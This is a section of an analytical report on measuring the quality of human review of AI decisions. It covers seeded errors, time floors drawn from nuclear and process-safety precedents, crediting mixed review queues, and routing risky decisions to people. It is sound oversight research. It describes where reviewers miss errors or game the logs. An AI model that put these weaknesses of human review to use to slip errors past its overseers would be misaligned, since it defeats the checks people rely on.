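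Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projections. After correcting for how they had sampled the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation. Some weapons seemed to pass through a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for projections onto loose items in a tray and 8% for projections onto bags. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws will score well on projections without getting better at finding weapons.

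For AI decisions, the best source of seeded errors is probably the AI's own past mistakes, found through appeals and audits, with names and details changed. Reviewers should receive these seeded decisions through the same software and in the same format as real ones. The organisation should replace them often and never show a reviewer the same one twice. It also needs a reliable way to withdraw each seeded decision before it affects anyone, because reviewers will approve some of them.

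Errors that staff plant may be easier to spot than the AI's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing the miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted errors, which would reveal any such difference. If reviewers miss 50% of the AI's errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2.5, and results on the planted errors make the review look much better than it is.

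The organisation groups seeded errors into bands of effective review time, such as 0–20 and 20–40 seconds, and plots the share caught in each band with its confidence interval. Five bands of 100 errors each require 500 seeded errors, which ten reviewers at the rate above would see in just over six working days. The measured time should end when the reviewer first marks the item as suspect, so that it excludes the write-up.

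Reviewers who choose their own pace may spend longer on harder errors, so it is better to give them different targets on randomly chosen days, use equally difficult errors at each pace, and group the results by target. The queue should also include items verified as correct, to measure false rejections. The airport data lacked a usable false alarm rate, so a screener who just stopped more bags would have appeared more skilled.

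Seeding errors can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. If 0.5% of the AI's decisions are wrong and the organisation adds another 2%, reviewers encounter errors five times as often and may become more alert. The measured catch rate would then apply only while the seeding continues.

### Other signs of real review

**Override rate against the AI's error rate.** Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is fair over thousands of decisions but not over 50, because at an error rate of 2% there is a 36% chance that all 50 are correct. The comparison does set a useful limit:

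catch rate ≤ override rate / AI error rate.

If 2% of AI decisions are wrong and reviewers override only 0.5%, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. Even a 2% override rate would be weak evidence that reviewers catch the errors, because most of the decisions they override could be correct.

The AI's error rate has to come from an independent check, not from the reviewers' own corrections. Without one, a change in approvals is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved agents' code 30.1% of the time in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones. They suspect, partly because comments declined, that reviewers got used to approving, but they had no measure of whether the code had improved.

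For a random sample of items, the software can hide the AI's answer until reviewers have recorded their own. If a reviewer disagrees with the AI on 10% of these items but overrides only 1% in ordinary work, the AI's answer is probably swaying the reviewer. That influence may be helpful, because the AI is sometimes right when the reviewer is wrong. Reviewing an item this way takes as long as deciding it unaided, and people may try harder when the software asks for their own answer.

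In an independent re-review, a second person can examine a random sample of approved AI decisions, with more time and without knowing the first reviewer's decision. If reviewers correctly stop 120 of 10,000 AI decisions, and a re-review of 500 of the 9,880 approved ones finds four errors, that suggests the reviewers missed about 79 errors and caught about 60% of the total. Because the re-review found only four errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 85%.

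Showing that errors are rare also takes a large sample. By a standard rule that Lijo applies to AI drafts, an auditor must check about 3/q items and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below q. For a rate of 1%, that is about 300 items. A second reviewer with the same training may miss the same errors, which makes the catch rate look too high.

### Surveillance, gaming and fast experts

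Logging every second of someone's work is intrusive, and the law on it is unsettled. The European Data Protection Board's *Employee monitoring* reports that France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, partly over three timing indicators. One flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and another recorded scanner downtime of ten minutes or more. Amazon said the indicators it was asked about supported employees and ultimately customers. PPC Land reports that France's Council of State later reversed the findings on all three indicators and cut the fine to €15 million. The case concerned warehouse work, so it does not settle what an employer may record about reviewers.

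Managers don't need to see individual records for much of this measurement. In Meta's experiments, researchers normally received only averages and other summary figures, and the system removed identifying data after 90 days. Team totals are enough to show that a quota is too tight. But Meta also used each engineer's viewing time to recommend reviewers, so data collected for one purpose can easily be used for another. Reviewers should know what the employer logs and what it may not use the logs for.

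Reviewers can also game the logs. Someone who must show 60 seconds per item can leave it open, move the mouse occasionally, and open the payslip without reading it. The pressure to do this is greatest when pay or discipline depends on recorded time, so employers should use recorded times to set workloads and seeded items to judge quality. Reviewers can game seeded items too, by stopping anything unusual or warning colleagues about known seeds. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores, which gives them a reason to learn what a projection looks like.

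A limit on speed alone would also mark some good reviewers as careless, such as the quick but accurate screener in the trial of AI-selected cervical cells. Reviewers with short times should therefore get more seeded items rather than a penalty. Testing companies face a similar problem when they use response-time thresholds to separate guesses from quick, competent answers. Logging which files reviewers open is fairer to experts than timing them, because even the fastest reader has to open a document to check it.

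## Below what time per item should review earn no reliability credit?

The minimum time per item depends on the kind of review. A safety analysis should give no credit for a review that was too short for the necessary steps, or for one done at a pace where tests have not shown that reviewers can tell wrong items from correct ones. On the earlier invented curve, where a reviewer catches nothing in the first 20 seconds, the minimum would be between 20 and 30 seconds. On the same curve, a reviewer would need about 52 seconds per item to stop half of all errors.

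### Time limits in nuclear and process safety

SPAR-H, a human reliability method that Gertman, Blackman and colleagues published for the NRC in 2005, gives no credit at all when people have too little time. The analyst starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and adjusts it for the time that operators have. If all other conditions are normal, the results are:

| Time available for the diagnosis | Probability of failure |
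|---|---|
| Inadequate | 1 |
| About two thirds of the nominal time | 0.1 |
| Nominal time | 0.01 |
| Up to twice the nominal time, and over 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| More than twice the nominal time, and over 30 minutes | 0.0001 |

SPAR-H has no fixed minimum time. The analyst compares the time people need with the time they have, and time is inadequate if the operators could not diagnose the problem whatever they did. SPAR-H's error probabilities don't suit review queues, because they describe trained crews in a control room. The IBM chip inspectors, for example, missed 23% of defects at their normal pace.

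Some nuclear rules do set a fixed time. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, tells its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) to expect that a plant can stay safe for about 30 minutes without operator action. ONR quotes guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency that a conservative analysis should not credit operators with diagnosing an event and starting to respond until a specified time has passed, such as 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site.

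ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It reasons that people are most likely to make errors just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. A plant's owner can argue for less time if the task is simple. For example, a crane driver is already in control of the load, and the right response to any alarm is to stop.

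The 30-minute rule also applies only to conservative analyses. For probabilistic analyses, ONR wants best estimates and does not require the rule. An estimate of how many AI errors get past reviewers is probabilistic. This precedent therefore supports a strict cutoff only where an organisation needs a deliberately cautious figure, for instance to show a regulator that its human review works.

US engineers seem to have moved from fixed times towards calculated ones. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, the 1984 edition of their standard set simple timing rules with conservative margins, for use early in a plant's design. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) still specified times that a design had to allow before operators' actions could receive credit. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time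 Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate, track and document the time manual actions need.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, considered a time criterion of its own and dropped it. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency identified the need in 1978 for a rule on which actions operators could take and which a plant had to automate. It assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful first phase of an accident and once in 1,000 later. In 2000 it closed the issue without a new requirement, because it judged that better training, new emergency procedures and a risk study of every plant had dealt with the concern. That counts against treating a time criterion as indispensable. However, the improved training included simulators of the operators' own plants, and an organisation that reviews AI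 decisions would need some equivalent.

Chemical and oil companies face the same question about alarms. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers list the independent safeguards against an accident and give each one a credit, often a tenfold reduction in risk. An operator who responds to an alarm can be one of these safeguards. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* says that any safeguard must be fast enough for the job, and that the company must validate, document and periodically audit it.

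*Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, by the consultancy The Petro Solutions, gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum response time when the operator can act from the control room, and much longer when someone has to go to the equipment. These figures describe common practice and are not legal requirements. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, sets no minimum time, but puts an alarm in a more demanding class if the company claims that it reduces risk more than tenfold. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credit them with a hundredfold reduction.

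None of these times applies to a review queue, where a reviewer starts a new diagnosis with every item and needs the minimum time again. The useful part of these precedents is that anyone who wants credit for human action must first show that people have enough time for it.

### Credit for checking someone else's work

Human reliability analysts also have standard values for a person who checks another's work. They come from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Sandia National Labs), which describes a method called THERP.

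| Kind of check | Probability of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials | 0.1 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.2 |
| One-off check, with something to alert the checker | 0.05 |
| Check that involves active work, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |
| Check by a second checker | 0.5 |

These values are uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, so 0.1 could mean anything from 0.02 to 0.5. They also aren't tied to a review time, so an analyst could use 0.1 to assume that people who spend three seconds on each decision catch 90% of an AI system's errors. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The THERP values are a reasonable starting point for a plant where a colleague checks valve positions against a written list, but they shouldn't replace a measured catch rate for AI review.

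### Answers that are too fast to count

Educational testing companies have a closer equivalent of a time floor. When a test has no consequences for the people who take it, some of them click through the questions without reading. In *Response Time Effort* (2005), Wise and Kong set a minimum time for each question and treated any faster answer as a guess. The threshold was 3 seconds for questions shorter than 200 characters, 10 seconds for those longer than 1,000, and 5 seconds for the rest. They then calculated each person's effort as

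effort = questions answered at or above the threshold / all questions.

Answers given faster than the thresholds were right about as often as random guesses. Schnipke and Scrams had described similar rapid guessing in 1997 among people running out of time near the end of a test. Their situation is closer to that of a reviewer with a quota.

Guo, Rios and colleagues (2016) proposed deriving the threshold from the answers themselves. For each response time on a question, the analyst calculates the share of correct answers among all those given in that time or less. The threshold is the time from which that share stays above chance, which is 25% for a question with four options.

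Thresholds of this kind are set low so that they rarely discard a real attempt. Wise and Kong's threshold for a 1,000-character question would be 5 seconds, although the question's roughly 170 words take about 40 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. Exceeding the threshold therefore shows only that the person may have tried. Likewise, a review that takes longer than a time floor is not necessarily adequate.

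The chance level needs more adjustment because a reviewer who approves everything can still have high overall accuracy. A reviewer who rejects items at random rejects incorrect and correct items at the same rate, so the false rejection rate replaces the chance level as the baseline for the share of errors caught.

### From precedents to a floor for review

Engineers routinely add up task times and work back from a required reduction in risk, and testing companies routinely discard answers that are too fast. No regulator or standards body appears to have combined these practices into a rule for people who review AI decisions. This report therefore proposes using the false rejection rate as the chance level, counting short reviews as no review, and crediting the rest at a cautious estimate of the measured catch rate. The figures in the examples below are invented.

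### Adding up the necessary steps

The simplest way to find a floor is to list what a reviewer must do to notice a particular error and add up the shortest time for each step. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method offers a template, because it divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. For a benefit decision in which the AI system may have used the wrong income, the list could be:

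| Step | Shortest time |
|---|---|
| Read the AI's decision and reason, about 40 words | 10 s |
| Open the payslip and find the income | 5 s |
| Compare it with the figure the AI used | 3 s |
| Decide whether the difference matters | 2 s |
| Total | 20 s |

Time spent on execution and coordination, such as writing up a rejection or consulting a colleague, does not count towards the minimum time per item because these steps happen after the reviewer has noticed the error.

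The times should come from the fastest competent reviewers, such as the quickest 5% on each step, because average times would disqualify many good reviews. Review time starts when the item opens. Similarly, ONR starts its 30-minute period when the plant alerts the operators, whereas the association of western European nuclear regulators starts it at the event itself.

Each type of error needs its own list. If checking the number of people in the household takes another 15 seconds, a 25-second review was long enough to check either the income or the household, but not both, so it should not earn credit for both types of error.

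*Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a similar procedure for plant operators. The analyst estimates how long the response takes, including deciding and acting, then checks whether the operator should get one LOPA credit, a failure probability of 0.1.

A list of steps can be wrong, because people may combine steps or notice an error without following the expected steps, as the IBM inspectors probably did with edge defects. If reviewers reliably catch seeded errors in less time than the list allows, the organisation should correct the list.

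### Finding the time at which reviewers do better than chance

The second method uses seeded errors and verified correct items, grouped by effective review time. Suppose each group contains n errors, of which reviewers catch a share c, and m correct items, of which they wrongly stop a share f. The reviewers have reliably done better than chance if

(c − f) − 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n + f(1 − f)/m) > 0.

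The left-hand side is the lower end of an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference. The approximation is rough when reviewers stop only a few items, and an exact method is better for a formal analysis. With 100 errors and 100 correct items in each group, the results might be:

| Effective review time | Errors caught | Correct items stopped | Difference, with 95% interval (percentage points) |
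|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 s | 4% | 3% | 1 (−4 to 6) |
| 20–30 s | 10% | 4% | 6 (−1 to 13) |
| 30–40 s | 28% | 4% | 24 (14 to 34) |
| 40–60 s | 47% | 5% | 42 (31 to 53) |
| Over 60 s | 70% | 5% | 65 (55 to 75) |

The floor is 30 seconds because the interval stays above zero from that point on. Reviewers probably catch some errors in reviews of 20 to 30 seconds, but 100 errors are too few to show it. If the organisation saw the same percentages with 400 errors and 400 correct items, the interval for that group would run from 2.5 to 9.5 points and the floor would drop to 20 seconds. An organisation gets no credit without testing, and one that wants credit for fast reviews has a reason to test more of them.

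The more groups are tested, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. If reviewers in all ten groups did no better than chance, at least one group would still pass about 22% of the time. Requiring every slower group to pass as well makes a false floor much less likely, and a second round of seeded errors can confirm the result.

This test can also set the floor too low to be useful. With enough data, reviews that catch 3% of errors and stop 1% of correct items would earn credit because they do slightly better than chance, even though nobody should rely on them.

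### Working back from the claimed risk reduction

An organisation may already have claimed a certain benefit from review in its safety analysis. It can then calculate how long reviewers need to deliver that benefit. If the catch rate follows a curve with intercept δ, time constant τ and ceiling λ, a credit of R requires

t = δ + τ × ln(λ/(λ − R)), for R below λ.

On the invented curve, δ is 20 seconds, τ is 40 seconds and λ is 0.9. A credit of 0.5 therefore needs

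t = 20 + 40 × ln(0.9/0.4) ≈ 52 seconds.

| Claimed credit | Errors that still get through | Effective review time needed | Most items in 6.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 30 s | 778 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 52 s | 446 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 80 s | 291 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 108 s | 216 |
| 0.9 | 10% | not achievable | – |

The earlier example's quota of 1,000 items is more than twice the number a reviewer can complete at a credit of 0.5. The item counts assume that reviewers spend all 6.5 hours examining content. If opening, recording and closing each item takes another 20 seconds, a reviewer can complete 323 items at that credit. L in Naito's capacity condition would then be at least 72 seconds, not counting time spent writing up rejections.

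The last row of the table is relevant to any organisation that borrows the tenfold credit from process safety. To reduce errors tenfold, reviewers must catch 90% of them. On this curve they approach that rate but never reach it, so the organisation could not justify the credit by lowering the quota. It would have to raise the maximum catch rate, for example by putting better evidence on the screen, or claim a smaller reduction.

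In this example, the review steps take at least 20 seconds, the seeded errors support a floor of 30 seconds, and a credit of 0.5 requires at least 52 seconds. An organisation that measures the catch rate separately for short and long reviews should set the floor at 30 seconds. If it instead gives every review a credit of 0.5, it should set the floor at 52 seconds, because shorter reviews catch too few errors to justify that credit.

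### Crediting a mixed queue

Real reviewers spend much longer on some items than on others. The proposed rule counts every item below the floor as unreviewed and credits the rest with the lower end of the confidence interval for the catch rate in their group:

credit = Σ sₖ × cₖ,

where sₖ is the share of items in group k and cₖ is the lower end of the interval for that group, or zero if the group is below the floor. In the following queue, half of the items below the floor took less than 20 seconds:

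| Effective review time | Share of items | Measured catch rate | Credited catch rate | Contribution to the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 s | 40% | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| 30–40 s | 20% | 28% | 19% | 3.8 points |
| 40–60 s | 25% | 47% | 37% | 9.3 points |
| Over 60 s | 15% | 70% | 61% | 9.2 points |
| Whole queue | 100% | 31% | – | 22% |

If the AI system makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, the safety analysis should assume that reviewers catch about 45 and miss 155. The best estimate is that they catch about 61, but this could easily be too high, and an organisation that relies on it has no margin for error.

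Using the lower end of the interval for every group is stricter than it seems, because the estimated catch rates are unlikely to all be too high. A single interval for all items above the floor would give a credit of about 25% instead of 22%. The stricter version is easier for an outsider to check, and the difference shrinks as the organisation adds more seeded errors.

The credit is lower if errors are more common among items that get short reviews. If items below the floor make up 40% of the queue but contain 60% of the errors, the credit falls from 22% to 15%. An independent re-review of approved items from above and below the floor can show whether this is happening. Where some errors do much more harm than others, the shares should reflect expected harm instead of the number of items.

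The credit should also allow for seeded errors being easier to catch than the AI system's own. If r is Ghanem's ratio of the miss rate on the AI's errors to the miss rate on seeded ones, the credited catch rate should be

1 − r × (1 − c), or zero if that is negative.

For the reviews of 40 to 60 seconds, where c is 37%, a ratio of 1.3 reduces the credit to 18%, and a ratio of 1.6 removes it. The ratio can matter more than another 20 seconds of review time. An organisation that hasn't measured the ratio should at least show how far a few plausible values would reduce the credit.

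### Objections to a floor

Credit depends on the catch rate, so reviewers can't earn it just by letting time pass, as they could if the rule rewarded time alone. If reviewers merely waited through half of the 40–60 second reviews and caught no errors in them, the measured catch rate for that group would fall from 47% to about 24% and the credited rate from 37% to about 16%. The organisation has to keep seeding errors after it introduces the floor, because earlier catch rates come from reviewers who had no reason to wait.

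A single floor also ignores differences in difficulty between items, so Wise and Kong gave longer questions a longer threshold. ONR starts from a general assumption and makes the plant's owner justify exceptions, listing conditions such as a clear signal, a simple action, no competing tasks and all the necessary information. An organisation could likewise set a general floor and allow a shorter one for simple items if it has the evidence. Too many categories would make testing impractical. Five types of item with five time groups each would need 2,500 seeded errors at 100 per group.

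Skilled reviewers may need less time than the floor requires. The quick but accurate screener in the cervical-cell trial had a median time of 46 seconds, so a floor of 52 seconds would have removed credit for more than half of that screener's work. The organisation can give experts a lower personal floor if they pass the same test on seeded errors. It should confirm the result with new errors, because about one in 40 reviewers who do no better than chance would pass by luck.

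A sharp cutoff is partly arbitrary, because a reviewer is unlikely to be much more reliable at 31 seconds than at 29. Smoother alternatives exist. The Sandia National Labs handbook estimates the probability that a control-room crew will fail to diagnose an event as 1 after one minute, 0.1 after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20 and 0.001 after 30. Another NRC method models uncertainty about time directly. For review, an analyst could fit a curve of error probability against time and apply it to every item.

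The argument for a cutoff is that there is little data on very short reviews and they would add little credit. In the mixed queue, the 40% of items below the floor would add less than 3 percentage points even at their measured catch rates. ONR recommends checking whether small changes in timing have large effects, and an organisation can do the same with its floor. Here the credit is 23% with a floor of 20 seconds, 22% with 30 seconds and 18% with 40 seconds, so the exact choice matters little. If moving the floor by a few seconds halved the credit, the organisation would need more data before relying on either figure.

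Enough time does not guarantee a good review. ONR warns that available time is never the only influence on operators and may not be the main one. SPAR-H lists seven factors besides time, including stress, complexity, training and the design of the equipment. More time would not have helped the programmers whose tests ignored refunds. A review above the floor should therefore earn credit only for the types of error that the organisation has seeded and reviewers have caught. If every seeded error in the benefits queue was a wrong income, a 70% catch rate should earn no credit for catching wrongly recorded disabilities.

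## What can be done when there are more decisions than hours to review them?

When an AI system makes more decisions than people can properly review, reviewers usually catch more errors by spending longer on fewer decisions, especially if the organisation can tell which ones are risky. Rushing through all of them is often the worst choice. Decisions that can't be undone need full review or a delay.

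Suppose one reviewer has 6.5 hours a day for 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. On the earlier invented curve, where a reviewer catches nothing in the first 20 seconds, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Review hours a day | Errors caught | Errors let through | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything for 23.4 s | 6.5 | 1.5 | 18.5 | Every decision looks reviewed |
| Hire staff and review everything for 54 s | 15 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 8.5 more hours of pay a day |
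| Slow the AI to 433 decisions and review each for 54 s | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 567 decisions have to wait |
| Review a random 433 for 54 s | 6.5 | 4.5 | 15.5 | Nobody looks at 567 decisions |
| Review the riskiest 200 for 117 s | 6.5 | 9.8 | 10.2 | Nobody looks at 800 decisions |
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | Nobody looks at any decision |

The figures for the riskiest 200 decisions assume that 12 of the 20 errors are among them. The slowed AI system makes only about nine errors a day because it makes fewer decisions.

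### Why fewer, longer reviews can catch more

At 23.4 seconds per decision, the reviewer spends 20 seconds working out what the case is about and 3.4 seconds looking for errors. Over 1,000 decisions, that adds up to only 57 minutes of looking for errors. If the reviewer uses the same total time to review 433 decisions for 54 seconds each, just over four hours go to looking for errors. The reviewer then catches 52% of the errors in those decisions, or 22% of all errors, compared with 7% when reviewing all 1,000.

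Even longer reviews catch fewer errors overall, because each extra second spent on a decision adds less to the chance of finding an error. A reviewer who spends 108 seconds on each of 217 decisions catches 80% of the errors in them, but only 17% of the errors in all the decisions. Someone other than the reviewer should choose which decisions to review, since a reviewer with a quota has a reason to pick the short ones.

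The result reverses if reviewers don't need the 20 seconds of start-up time and the curve is otherwise the same. Reviewing every item for 23.4 seconds would then catch 40% of errors, while reviewing a random 433 items for 54 seconds each would catch 29%.

The result also reverses if enough errors are obvious at a glance. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors within five seconds, while the remaining errors follow the original curve. Reviewing everything is then better once obvious errors make up more than about 23% of the total. At 23%, either method catches about 26% of errors. A reviewer who instead glances at all 1,000 decisions for five seconds each, then spends the remaining time on a random 340 of them, catches about 34%.

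In cervical screening, a quick look at every slide worked better than a full check of a sample. Laboratories recheck slides that a screener has called negative, either by re-examining a random 10% in full or by looking briefly at all of them. *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing. A metaanalysis* (Schenck, 2000) combined 14 studies of rapid review and compared them with older data on full rescreening. Rapid review of all the slides found 4.7 times as many additional abnormal slides as full rescreening of 10%, and 7.9 times as many high-grade lesions. Only about 9% of the slides that rapid reviewers found suspicious were abnormal, so the method also created extra work.

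*Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, describes a recommended rapid check of 60 seconds per slide. At that pace, 100 slides take 100 minutes, whereas ten slides at 4.8 minutes each take 48. Rapid review would take about twice as long, but it found more than four times as many abnormal slides. Trained screeners probably recognise many abnormal cells almost at once. Another screener had already examined every slide, so the result doesn't justify rushing the first review. At least two Welsh laboratories mixed in slides known to be abnormal to test whether their rapid reviews worked.

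### What a sample cannot do

A random sample can show how often an AI system is wrong, but only if the organisation allows for the errors that reviewers miss. In the example, the reviewer finds 4.5 errors in 433 decisions, which suggests an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%. Reviewers need to spend longer on each decision to measure the error rate than to catch as many errors as possible.

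In SNAP, the US food assistance programme, state auditors measure errors by re-examining the files of randomly chosen households and interviewing the recipients again. The programme penalises states for these errors, and from October 2027, states whose errors amount to 6% or more of benefits are due to pay at least 5% of benefit costs (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). This gives states a strong reason to make fewer mistakes, but the audits don't stop wrong payments to households outside the sample. To prevent those, experienced staff in some states check cases before the first payment.

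Reviewing a sample can deter errors only if someone who can prevent them bears the consequences. Penalties may lead a company to improve its AI system, but they come too late for anyone the system has already harmed. If reviewers check a random 433 of 1,000 decisions, a wrong decision has a 57% chance of going unreviewed and a 78% chance overall of getting through.

Reviewers should therefore start with the irreversible decisions. If 100 of the 1,000 decisions are irreversible, the reviewer can spend 108 seconds on each in three hours and catch 80% of their errors. In the remaining 3.5 hours, the reviewer can check 233 of the other decisions at 54 seconds each. If errors are equally common in both groups, the reviewer catches about 4.0 errors a day instead of 4.5, but far more of those in irreversible decisions.

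Even a full review misses some errors, so it also helps to delay the decision from taking effect, which gives the affected person time to object or a second reviewer time to look at the case. If nobody checks the decision during that time, the delay only postpones the harm. The delay itself also harms someone who is waiting for food assistance.

Undoing an AI agent's actions afterwards is often not a substitute for reviewing them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restored agents can also repeat actions they already completed, including payments.

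### Sending only the risky decisions to people

An organisation can have people review only the decisions that are most likely to be wrong. How well this works depends on how well the organisation can identify those decisions, which is separate from how accurate the AI system is.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence level below which an answer would go to a clinician, then tested that rule on the other half. A system qualified if its answers and the clinicians' together were reliably right at least 76% of the time. These are four of the results:

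| System | Accuracy alone | Share sent to people | Estimated accuracy with review | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5 needed less human review than GPT-5.4, and its stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, but its result was so close to the 76% target that the true figure could be below it. Gemini-3.1-Pro's stated confidence took only five values, and no cut-off met the target unless people reviewed every answer.

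The exact share of cases sent to human review is a noisy way to compare systems. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to when it was right, yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on only 33.9%. Qwen's nearest usable cut-off sent many more cases to people than the target required. A similar overshoot may explain part of the difference between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5.

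Chatrath and colleagues also did not measure how well the clinicians would do. They assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end with the right answer. The accuracy with review is

R = A × p + (1 − A) × h,

where A is the share of answers accepted without review, p is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. GPT-5.4 would still qualify if h were 80.5%, and Sonnet 5 if it were 67.7%. If the clinicians approved everything, both systems would remain at about 73% and miss the target. The formula also implies that about 16% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 without review were wrong, and about 22% of those accepted from GPT-5.4.

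Chohlas-Wood simulated two ways to choose which SNAP cases staff should check. A statistical risk score picks out households whose payments are likely to be wrong, while an AI model flags a specific problem, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Twenty-seven jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) started with error rates of 6% or more. In the simulation, risk scores alone brought 25 of them below 6%, AI flags alone brought 19, and a combination brought 26. Where both methods worked, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

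This advantage depends on assumptions about an AI tool that nobody has yet tested on real case files. In the simulation, checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. Checking one part of a case without a flag takes 10 minutes and corrects a real error 50% of the time. The combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied these figures one at a time. AI flags also can't reveal income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. In the combined method, staff who check a flag don't search the rest of that case, so they could miss an undisclosed job too.

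The cut-off for human review can also depend on how busy reviewers are. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, show that the cheapest rule is to send a case to a person when the AI system's chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of adding the case to the queue / cost of an error).

If an error costs $100 and adding a case to a short queue costs $10, people should review cases in which the AI system is less than 90% likely to be right. If a backlog raises the cost of adding a case to $30, the cut-off falls to 70%. A decision with an 80% chance of being right would go to a reviewer on a quiet day but take effect unchecked on a busy one. That may be efficient, but it is hard to justify to the person affected, and the organisation should at least record which cut-off applied.

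The organisation also learns nothing about the accuracy of decisions it doesn't review. If it wrongly concludes that the AI system handles some type of case well, it stops reviewing those cases and may never discover the mistake. Saketos and colleagues reduce this risk by assuming the worst plausible accuracy until reviewers have checked enough cases. An organisation can also reserve some time for random checks of decisions that seem safe. Forty minutes a day is enough for 20 checks of two minutes each, or 400 in 20 working days.

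Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, propose taking account of reviewers' fatigue when deciding which cases to send them. They simulated the reviewers, and in one example accuracy rises from 90% to 100% and then falls towards 70% as cases accumulate. English breast-screening readers showed no such drop over 200 cases, so an organisation would need to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes before using this method.

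All of this work relies on assumptions about how well reviewers perform. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, as does *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which sets cut-offs for a fixed review budget. None of the methods lets a reviewer's accuracy vary with the time available per item. Sending people fewer cases could help more than these calculations suggest, because each case would get more time. It could also help less, because the remaining cases may be the hardest.

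### Hiring reviewers or slowing the AI

Hiring more reviewers is the simplest solution while the number of decisions is stable. Reviewing all 1,000 decisions for 54 seconds each takes 15 hours, the work of 2.3 reviewers. At the $40 an hour that Chohlas-Wood assumes for experienced staff, the additional 8.5 hours cost $340 a day. Reviewers would catch about six more errors than with the random sample, at about $58 per additional error. That is cheap if an error does thousands of dollars of harm, but reviewers would still miss nearly half of the errors.

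If the number of decisions grows by 30% a year, the same review will need five reviewers after three years. Naito calculates that at this rate, doubling a fixed review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth has a more lasting effect.

An organisation that runs its own AI system can limit the number of decisions directly. A patent office or a journal can't do this so easily, because outsiders use AI to write the submissions. Naito proposes a scheme for such institutions called Flow-by-Flow, which has three parts:

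- a score that estimates the work in each submission from countable features, such as pages, claims and references;
- a limit on the hours reviewers work in each period;
- an extra cost, paid in a person's own time, for submissions that exceed the normal score or number.

No one has to judge the content to calculate the score. Naito's example of the extra requirement is a wait at an office that checks the submitter's identity. If the base wait is two hours, a submission scoring eight times the threshold would require a wait of 16 hours. Naito gives this example only to show that such a mechanism is possible and does not recommend it as it stands, partly because it would burden disabled people and those who live far away. Rich applicants could also pay others to wait.

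In 100,000 simulated cases, Flow-by-Flow delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. The simulations assumed that submissions grow by 10% to 27% a year, that the work per submission grows by 10% to 40%, and that the score initially removes 50% to 95% of the load. The last range isn't based on data, because nobody has tried the scheme. In most cases, the advantage disappears if applicants learn to evade the score within about six years. Naito thinks they might need only one or two years. When the European Patent Office began charging more for additional claims in 2008, applicants wrote fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

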